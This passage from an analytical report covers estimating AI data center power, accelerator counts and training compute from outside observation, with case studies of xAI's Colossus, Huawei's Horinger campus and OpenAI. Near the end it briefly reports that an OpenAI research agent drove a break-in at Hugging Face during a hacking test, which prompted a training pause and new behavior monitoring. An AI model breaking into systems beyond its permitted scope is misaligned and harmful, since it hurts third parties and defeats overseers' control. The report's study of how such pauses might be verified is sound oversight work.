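Facility power therefore passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June, roughly three to five months after Musk's announcement. If power grew steadily between those dates, it passed 1 GW around May 10, which fits the January forecast, though the chips probably arrived in large batches. IT power passed 1 GW later, but before Epoch AI's late November update, which moved Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle.

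The January claim is false under any definition of power, because the turbines supplying the site had a combined rating of 495 MW that month and couldn't have generated a gigawatt. By mid-May, Cleanview put generating capacity at about 1.3 GW. That is nearly twice the facility power Epoch AI estimated for early April, but it is a measure of the turbines' potential output, not of how much power the computers could use.

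SpaceX's prospectus fits the other evidence much better than Musk's post does. It lists clusters of about 210 and 220 MW and a further expansion of more than 400 MW, for a total of about 830 MW. Epoch AI assumes that this is the power of the AI servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives the 946 MW in the table. Two separate calculations support a total of about this size. The cooling equipment could handle about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines could supply about 900 MW.

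These checks are fairly independent, because the cooling equipment is in Memphis and the turbines are in Southaven. But we can't tell from them what SpaceX meant by "compute power". If the term meant all IT power, the June figure would be 830 MW instead of 946 MW, and estimates of 850 and 900 MW are compatible with either figure.

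## From megawatts to accelerators and training compute

Outsiders usually want to know a site's power because it helps them estimate how many chips the site holds and how large a model its owner could train there. Most of the numbers needed to convert power into a chip count are in manufacturers' data sheets. Training compute also depends on how the owner uses the chips, which outsiders mostly have to assume.

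### From power to chips

Epoch AI calculates the number of chips like this:

chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power the accelerator alone can draw. The server overhead is the whole server's power divided by the power of its accelerators. The IT overhead of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI based this figure on expert advice and a reference design for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack.

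Readers can check these numbers for the H100 against Nvidia's documents. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 W. Its data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips, gives a maximum of about 10.2 kW. That is 1,275 W per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's rating, which is the server overhead. With the IT overhead, each H100 needs about 1,454 W, so 100 MW of IT power can run about 69,000 of them.

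Using the rating of the server's power supplies instead would be a mistake. Nvidia lists six supplies of 3.3 kW each, or 19.8 kW in total, almost twice what the server can draw.

For the GB200 generation, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1,833 W of server power per chip, or 132 kW per 72-GPU rack. With IT overhead, each chip needs 2,090 W, so 100 MW is enough for about 48,000 chips. The figures in SpaceX's prospectus for Colossus 2 work out to 1,910 W per chip, 4% more than the 1,833 W of server power.

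Misreading a chip's name can cause a larger error than any of these overheads. A "GB200" is strictly a unit with two B200 GPUs, so the 72-GPU rack contains 36 GB200s. According to Epoch AI, companies that mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but an analyst who took the name literally would count 100,000.

The next formula converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents:

H100e = chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

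The divisor is the H100's peak speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia notes in a footnote that the speed without sparsity is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI uses the lower speed because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. The H100's listed 16-bit speed with sparsity is also 1,979 trillion, so the two are easy to confuse.

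For the newer chips, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's 16-bit figure for the whole rack, 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity. Dividing by 72 chips, and then by two to remove the sparsity speedup, gives 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. The 8-bit speed is twice that, or 5 × 10^15, so each chip equals 2.53 H100e.

| 100 MW of IT power | H100 | GB200 generation |
|---|---|---|
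| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| IT power per chip | 1,454 W | 2,090 W |
| Number of chips | 69,000 | 48,000 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s per chip | 1.979 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| H100e | 69,000 | 121,000 |

The newer chips therefore provide almost 1.8 times as much computing for the same power, so a data center that uses them can do more computing before it reaches a legal reporting threshold set in megawatts.

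The IT overhead is the least certain number so far. Epoch AI's 90% range for it is 1.00 to 1.35, so 100 MW could support from 58,000 to 78,000 H100s. The typical value still seems reasonable. For an H100, multiplying the two overheads by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 2.5 watts of facility power per watt of chip power, the same ratio Epoch AI uses to estimate the power needs of all the AI chips sold worldwide.

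### When the chip type is unknown

Most owners don't announce which chips are in a building. When they don't, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened, to allow time for installation. For a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. For a Google data center opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU.

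Converting a data center's power capacity into a number of accelerators depends on knowing which chips its owner bought. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that companies don't disclose exact sales for most chips, and that Nvidia has provided the most information about its recent generations. Nvidia often discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI uses this share to divide the chips among owners.

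The three-month lag is an average, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.5 to six months. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery. The lag matters most when a company is switching between chip generations, because a building that opens then could contain either one.

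Custom chips make this harder. Amazon's Trainium has no outside seller whose revenue an analyst could study, so Epoch AI relies on Amazon's own statements, and it isn't clear whether these count chips delivered or chips in operation. Amazon also hasn't published official power specifications for its servers. Epoch AI estimates 871 W of IT power for each Trainium2 chip from its study of Amazon's data centers, so it can't test the estimate on those data centers.

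For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74, the combined server and IT overhead of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Google's servers have a different design, so their overhead may well differ. Google also buys Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about a quarter of its AI computing power at the end of 2025. An analyst may know Google's overall mix of chips without knowing which ones are in a particular building.

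By Epoch AI's figures, 100 MW would power Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 75,000 H100e, or Google TPUs equivalent to about 101,000. Both are between the results for the H100 and the GB200 generation. An analyst who knows only that the chips are one of these types can use the middle of the range, about 91,000 H100e, and the true figure should be within a factor of 1.33 of that.

Colossus 1 is a good test of estimating computing capacity from power because its power (300 MW, according to Anthropic) and chip breakdown (276,000 H100e in total) are both public. An analyst who knew only the 300 MW and assumed H100s would estimate 206,000 H100e, which is 25% too low. Assuming only GB200-generation chips would give 363,000 H100e, which is 32% too high.

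The same breakdown can be used to check the overheads. If the B200s at Colossus 1 each use as much server power as those in the 72-GPU rack, the servers need 310 MW and all the IT equipment needs 353 MW. Anthropic's "more than 300 megawatts" is closer to the server figure. An analyst who mistook server power for IT power would underestimate the number of chips by 12%.

The conversion has also worked fairly well for a whole company. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

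### From chips to training compute

Training compute is a speed multiplied by a time:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. Suppose the chips achieve 30% of their 8-bit peak speed and the whole 100 MW site works on one model. The H100s then perform:

69,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The newer chips perform:

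48,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilization is the hardest factor to estimate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a chip processes per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak speed. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), two of these are the multiplication and addition needed to run the model, and about four go to working out how to adjust the parameters.

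If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, an analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six, without knowing anything about the data center. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter and token counts.

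Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, but notes that larger runs lose more time. A run on only 64 GPUs already loses 10–15% to exchanging data. If developers split the model into four stages on different chips, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch, which wastes another 15–25%. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, placing a job on randomly chosen servers can make it two to three times slower.

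Measured values can be much lower than 40%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for one model during steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips. The average over all of pretraining was 18%, because the system took time to return to full speed after each restart. That average covers only the steps the system carried out, so even 18% is a little too high for the formula if the seconds include periods when training had stopped completely. In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model may also have to wait for other chips to generate answers.

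The lowest utilization figure, about 11%, is for xAI's Colossus. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites it from a report by The Information, which put rival laboratories at about 40%. The Bug.hr article also says that xAI combined different generations of chips in one cluster, so faster chips had to wait for slower ones. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg on the mismatched chips and on delays between Colossus 1 and the company's other data centers.

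An outsider still couldn't determine utilization from a power reading. Chips can be busy moving data to and from memory while doing little arithmetic, so *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* looks for a link between utilization and power only in runs limited by arithmetic speed.

### What changes with 16-bit arithmetic

H100 and GB200-generation chips are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. At 30% utilization, the two 100 MW sites would therefore perform 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26 16-bit FLOP in 90 days.

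In practice the difference may be smaller, because communication and other delays usually keep a run that switches to 8-bit from becoming twice as fast. Suppose a run achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak and becomes 1.5 times as fast in 8-bit. It now does as much work as 60% of the 16-bit peak, which is 30% of the 8-bit peak, so its utilization has fallen from 40% to 30%.

Analysts can easily combine a utilization figure with the wrong peak speed. Beam's 21% is relative to the 16-bit peak, so multiplying it by the 8-bit peak would overestimate the training compute by a factor of two. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses arithmetic as low as 4-bit but still divides by the 16-bit peak, to compare how fast each method trains. The reports about Colossus don't make clear which peak the 11% and 40% refer to.

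The 30% assumed in the examples above is fairly optimistic, because it equals 60% of the 16-bit peak, which is almost three times what Beam achieved.

### How much of the site, and for how long?

A developer rarely uses all its chips to train one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

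Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would use it to train frontier models. Yet the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Anyone who assumed that Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of GPUs in the run by a factor of about three.

More computing power doesn't always lead to a larger training run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though Epoch expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

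The length of a training run is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It thinks runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. Nine months is therefore a rough upper limit, but a run could be much shorter.

### Which errors matter most

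These uncertainties multiply, so the way to combine them is through their logarithms. If each factor has an 80% chance of being within a factor f of its central value, and the errors are independent, the combined factor F is:

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

The factor of 1.4 for power is Epoch AI's estimate of the accuracy of its own power figures, which it derives mostly from cooling equipment. The other ranges in the table are rough choices based on the evidence above, and the calculation treats each as an 80% interval.

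| Quantity | Range | Factor either way | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, if the estimate is 100 MW | 71–140 MW | 1.4 | 9% |
| Chip type | 688–1,211 H100e per MW | 1.33 | 7% |
| Utilization | 11–40% | 1.91 | 34% |
| Length of the run | 60–180 days | 1.73 | 25% |
| Share of the site used | One third to all | 1.73 | 25% |
| Training compute | | 3.0 | 100% |

An outsider could therefore estimate the site's H100e to within a factor of about 1.55, but the compute of a training run there only to within a factor of three. Utilization contributes most to the uncertainty in training compute, and the three quantities that depend on the owner's behavior account for 84% of it. A perfect measurement of the site's power would reduce the factor only from 3.0 to about 2.85, while a perfect figure for utilization would reduce it to 2.4. Including the range for the IT overhead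 would hardly change the result.

Different ranges would change these shares. If the owner announced that it had trained for 100 days on the whole site, utilization would be by far the largest remaining uncertainty. The errors may also be correlated, since a developer that uses more chips for one run may get lower utilization.

For a 100 MW site, the middle values in the table give about 1 × 10^26 FLOP, with an 80% range of roughly 0.3 to 3 × 10^26, if the utilization figures refer to the 16-bit peak. If they refer to the 8-bit peak, all three numbers double. The earlier results of 3.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 are higher mainly because they assume that one run uses the whole site at high utilization.

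A power estimate is more useful for setting an upper limit on training compute. If a site with 100 MW of GB200-generation chips spent nine months on a single training run at 40% of its 8-bit peak, it would perform 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3.1 × 10^27 if the true power were 1.4 times the estimate. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident that nobody had done a run of 10^28 FLOP at that site alone.

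### Checking the method against Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one of the few published estimates available for comparison among recent frontier models. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1, which would need about 145 MW of IT power.

An analyst who knew that power and the chip type, and assumed 90 days at 30% utilization, would get:

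100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 8% below Epoch AI's estimate, but the analyst would need to know that the run used about 100,000 H100e. The whole site had 276,000 H100e by July 2025, and assuming that all of them were used to train Grok 4 would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

The close agreement is also weak evidence that the 30% is right. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 102 days on 100,000 chips. At full 8-bit speed the chips would have performed 1.75 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, so the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies a utilization of 28.5%. Epoch AI based both estimates on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, not on measurements, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

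If utilization was 11%, as The Information reported for Colossus, the same H100-hours would amount to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or half that if the 11% refers to the 16-bit peak. The 11% may not apply to Grok 4, however, because the problems Bloomberg described arose when xAI tried to connect Colossus 1 to other sites and combine different generations of chips. A run on 100,000 similar chips in one place should be more efficient. Even so, Grok 4's training compute could plausibly be well below 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

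Electricity provides a weak check. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which is an average of about 126 MW over 102 days. Colossus 1 had 150 MW of grid power by May 2025, plus its gas turbines, so it could have supplied this run or a much larger one. Electricity use also doesn't show how much useful arithmetic the chips did.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch doesn't seem to have published a comparable estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026, so outsiders have nothing recent to test the method against. Training runs may have grown a great deal since Grok 4. If xAI used all 1.11 million H100e at Colossus 2 for 90 days at 30% utilization, it could train a model with 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

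Epoch AI has also estimated training compute from models' benchmark scores when developers disclosed too little. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. They are roughly as uncertain as estimates based on a site's power. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when they answer, which may change how their scores relate to their training compute.

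## Applying the method in China

Most of the sites outsiders have measured closely are in the United States, where permits, utility filings and lawsuits fill gaps in the satellite images. The method is harder to apply in China because the available documents are different and the equipment can look different. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Huawei designs AI chips, runs a cloud service and trains its own models, so the campus also shows how much outsiders can learn about an integrated firm.

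### Where to look

Huawei announced the campus, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so observers did not have to find it. Other Chinese sites may also be easier to search for than American ones, since the government steers data centers toward a few inland regions with plenty of land and power. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* dates Horinger's history as a hub to 2011, when China Telecom began work on a data center there. Local officials now count 62 projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026).

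In Ulanqab, another hub in Inner Mongolia, some data centers carry their owners' names, including Huawei, the social media company Kuaishou and the data center operator VNET, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which draws on a visit by CNN. State media also publish pictures of named sites, such as the drone photographs of Horinger, all dated June 4, 2026, in People's Daily's *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026).

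A building's shape can still mislead analysts. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's data center in Guian, in the southwestern province of Guizhou, which imitates a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge. An analyst looking for large halls with flat, pale roofs could easily miss it.

### Power at Horinger

The Horinger campus has three zones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a condensed version of the report, describes nearly identical three-story buildings in all of them, with very different cooling equipment on the roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it has no visible cooling equipment. Roofs in the South zone have many more units. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at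 least six months, so the difference probably wasn't just due to a pending delivery. Epoch AI concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out.

Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling. Epoch AI's cooling model gives them a combined 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) instead uses 216 MW, apparently because it multiplies their capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Three of the buildings, with 170 MW, were running by August 2026.

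| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100e added | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | By June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 | Moving fans |
| 4 (South) | By May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 (South) | By August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 | Moving fans |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 | Local government filing |
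| 6 (South) | February 2028 (forecast) | 135 MW | 37,000 | Earlier construction times |

The 76% is an average for an area where banks and telecom companies also have data centers, so Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three running buildings, the buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e instead of 170 MW and 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI treated condensed water vapor above cooling towers as a sign of activity, in addition to the colored edges that moving fans leave in an image. On March 5, 2026, vapor was visible at Building 1 but not at Building 4, where a crane was still standing. Both buildings had the same weather, so this is fairly good evidence that Building 4 wasn't yet at full load. This sign works best in winter, because vapor condenses more easily in cold air. In May and August, Epoch AI relied on the fans and, at one building,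 the cars.

As cross-checks on the cooling model's estimate of 286 MW, Xataka reports 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. If all three figures refer to IT power, the substation figure is 6% above the model's estimate and the generator figure is 20% below it. But if the substation's 304 MW also has to run the cooling, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave about 217 MW for the computers. How closely the substation figure agrees with the cooling model therefore depends on what each figure covers.

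### Equipment that looks different

The Memphis substations were easy to compare because their transformers stood in the open. Chinese substations are often indoors, so analysts have to find their capacity in a document or estimate it from the size of the building. The Federation of American Scientists lists several reasons for indoor substations, including noise reduction and switchgear that uses insulating gas.

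The three-story halls at Horinger also affect the floor-space check. An analyst who divided a hall's power by its roof area would get three times the true density and might wrongly reject a reasonable estimate.

A different cooling design could cause a larger error. At the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which the energy company Envision is building, liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so the site doesn't need central chiller plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Other equipment must still remove the heat, so an analyst who counted only chillers would underestimate the site's power. Cold weather may also let owners install less cooling equipment. Horinger's average annual temperature is 6.7 °C, though the equipment must still cope with the hottest summer days.

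### Chips from the same company

The chip brand at Horinger is easier to guess than at most sites, because Huawei has good reason to fill its buildings with its own Ascend chips. Huawei's documents also mention "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models. To work out which Ascend chips are there, Epoch AI used its figures for Huawei's chip sales, which are themselves estimates, and assumed a four-month gap between sale and use. Epoch AI estimated that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

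By Huawei's own figures, a 910C equals around 0.76 H100e, so the estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly a factor of two either way. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.7 of the true total. For an American site with an unknown chip type, the errors in power and chip type suggest a factor of about 1.55, so Horinger is only slightly harder to estimate.

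The sales data are the weak point. As with Amazon's Trainium, there is no outside seller's revenue to study, but Huawei depends on an outside manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Cottier and Bye cite Epoch AI's estimate of 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs sold by the end of March 2026, or 1.51 million in total. Subtracting SemiAnalysis' figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves about 195,000 for the first quarter of 2026, close to a quarter of its 2025 figure. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates may not be independent, since Epoch AI partly bases its chip counts on other analysts' estimates.

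By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger used about 11% of the 910Cs sold, a plausible share for a flagship site. A share above 100% would have exposed a mistake, but half or twice as many chips would also have been plausible.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data center. The Horinger case partly supports their argument. The images were enough to estimate the site's power, but the estimate of its chip count also depends on sales estimates and rack occupancy, which the images can't show.

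Newer chips may not give the campus more computing capacity per megawatt. The running buildings have about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Building 6 would have about 274, because Epoch AI assumes that each of its Ascend 950DT chips equals about half an H100e and uses more power than a 910C. An analyst who expected each generation to deliver more 8-bit computing per watt, as Nvidia's have, would overestimate the building's capacity.

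### Chinese documents

Local announcements can be as useful as an American permit. Around September 23, 2026, a local government reported that Building 2 had finished its "completion acceptance filing". Epoch AI took this as the end of construction and allowed three more months to install the servers, which gives the December date. The building already looked structurally complete in an image from June, so images alone might have suggested an earlier date.

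Other Chinese records can include the planned number and type of chips, which American permits rarely do. In 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, in western China. The United States had banned the export of these chips to China. The documents were good evidence of what the companies wanted to install, but they couldn't show that anyone had obtained the chips. Energy reviews and environmental assessments have the same limitation, because officials normally carry them out before a project is built.

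Investigators in China also have fewer opponents of data centers to learn from. Lawsuits and regulatory challenges produced much of the evidence about xAI's turbines and Meta's power contract, whereas Antena 3 reports that public opposition to data centers in China is nonexistent. Job advertisements can supply a small part of the missing evidence. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, advertised for a senior data center engineer in Ulanqab, and that analysts took this as a hint that it was planning a site there.

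None of these sources shows who uses the chips. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a variety of customers. According to ABC Color, local officials claim that more than 80% of the New Area's computing capacity serves Beijing. Huawei could be training its own models there or renting the chips out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like identity checks on customers.

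### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI concludes that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 and will remain far behind it until at least 2028. Even at the upper end of the estimate's interval, 141,000 H100e, Horinger would have 13% of Colossus 2's 1.11 million.

Xataka interprets the report as evidence that China's bottleneck is chips, not electricity. The comparison between the two sites supports this less clearly than it seems, because the larger factor in the 14-fold computing gap is the size of the sites. Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger and about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Huawei may have built a smaller campus because it lacked chips, but the images can't show that.

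Production figures are stronger evidence. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, when Huawei's weaker chips will be more of a limit. Some chips may also be idle. ABC Color reports that Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average.

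Measuring in H100e can also exaggerate the gap for some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia B200 is about 3.3 times as fast as a 910C in 8-bit arithmetic but has only about double the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data. Bandwidth matters especially when a model handles long inputs or outputs.

### Rival figures

An official total for Horinger may conflict with Epoch AI's estimate. The New Area's documents list about 150,000 petaflops of deployed computing power (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations a second), including 146,000 for AI. Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100e for Huawei's three buildings equals 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which would be more than the official total for the whole area.

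ABC Color reports the official figure without stating the number format. If the officials counted 16-bit operations and Ascend chips are half as fast in that format, Huawei's share would be about 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the AI total, which is plausible. If they counted 8-bit operations, Epoch AI's estimate must be too high, though the official total would still fall within the estimate's interval. The authorities could settle this by stating the format and the date of the count.

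Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one belonging to VNET and the other to Huawei, in the eastern city of Wuhu. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center built entirely on Chinese*, James (2026) reports that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. If its chips are as efficient as Huawei's, the site would overtake Horinger once it was running about 170 MW of IT power. If the address were known, a recent high-resolution image would show whether the site has enough cooling for this.

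Such an image could help check claims about Galaxy. Global Times reported in August 2026 that the campus was complete and could support a million GPUs, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis visited in September and found that Envision had built the first 120 MW of up to 800 MW. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 120 MW is enough for about 80,000 chips. A million would need 1.5 GW, so the million-GPU figure could describe the plan but not what Envision had built.

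DeepSeek's site could become a better test of the method, because the planned number and type of chips are already public. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia and to use them for inference. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for Building 6, the chips would need about 284 MW of IT power and provide 78,000 H100e. If DeepSeek confirms the number when the chips are running, analysts can compare it with an estimate based on the cooling equipment. They would need to do this before DeepSeek expands the site toward its planned gigawatt.

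## What observation from outside cannot show

Even if an analyst had found a site, knew its exact power and had identified every chip, they still couldn't tell who was using the chips, what the chips were computing or how capable the resulting model would be. Sharper images wouldn't help, because the buildings, transformers and cooling towers are the same whatever the chips are doing.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

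Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips, but it can only guess that Google DeepMind is the user. Google also needs computing power for its own products and for cloud customers such as Anthropic. If Google gave half the chips in Omaha to a different user, the cooling towers would remove about the same amount of heat, so observing them would probably not reveal the change.

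Outsiders would need to know a developer's share of each site to add up its total compute, so the best totals come from the developers themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's capacity would grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

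The purpose of the work is also hard to observe. Power readings taken every second might distinguish training from inference, but outsiders don't have them, and the mix of work keeps changing. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that connects the company's Fairwater sites and lets it divide work among them, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data (training data that models write). Microsoft does this to keep as many chips busy as possible, which also makes the total load less informative about the kind of work being done.

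Internal research is the hardest use of a data center to detect because it may never lead to a product. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI, one of these models later drove a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An analyst who tried to match OpenAI's computing power to its public models would have missed these runs.

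The growth of a developer's data centers doesn't show how fast its training runs are growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2 times a year, but notes that developers may increase training compute fivefold a year. At those rates, the stock would grow by a factor of 4.8 over two years and training runs by a factor of 25, so a run that used 10% of the stock would be followed two years later by one that used 52%.

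Some owners are becoming more open, mainly about things that affect neighbors. Bass (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* that in November 2026 OpenAI promised to avoid non-disclosure agreements in data center deals and to provide clear data on noise, water and energy use. Energy data would improve estimates of a site's power and activity, but none of the pledges Bass describes concerns what the chips compute.

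### Could outsiders have confirmed OpenAI's pause?

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that this run restarted on August 28.

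This is a useful test of outside observation because a pause is a simple claim about activity, and an agreement to slow AI development would probably involve much longer pauses.

To detect OpenAI's two-week pause, an outside observer would first have needed to know where and when to look. OpenAI named no site and didn't give the dates, so the pause could have happened at any time between the July incident and the announcement. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a report by The Guardian, the company would not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when it would end.

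The power load might hardly have changed, even at the right building in the right weeks. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer-facing products also continued. Any of this work could have used the chips the pause freed. So could the new monitoring of the models' behavior, which OpenAI estimates needs about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

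Suppose the paused training normally used 10% of the company's computing power. If other work had taken over all of its chips, the total load would have stayed about the same. If those chips had stood idle, the load would have fallen by less than 10%, because idle chips still draw some power. Thermal images are far too imprecise to show such a change, and a drop in a meter reading could equally be due to repairs.

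The restart may have been the best opportunity to confirm OpenAI's account from outside, since it has an exact date. Someone with fast power readings from the right site could have looked for a change in the load on August 28. But no outside group seems to have published an attempt to confirm either the pause or the restart. OpenAI's August and September accounts are consistent with each other, which is mildly reassuring, but both come from OpenAI.

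A complete shutdown would be much easier to check than a partial pause. If a developer switched off a whole self-built campus as promised, the fans would stop and the cooling equipment would go cold, and a thermal drone could confirm both. OpenAI's pause covered only some of its work, and the company uses many sites, most of which belong to others. Outsiders probably could not verify a promise to stop only one kind of training.

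### When one run uses several sites

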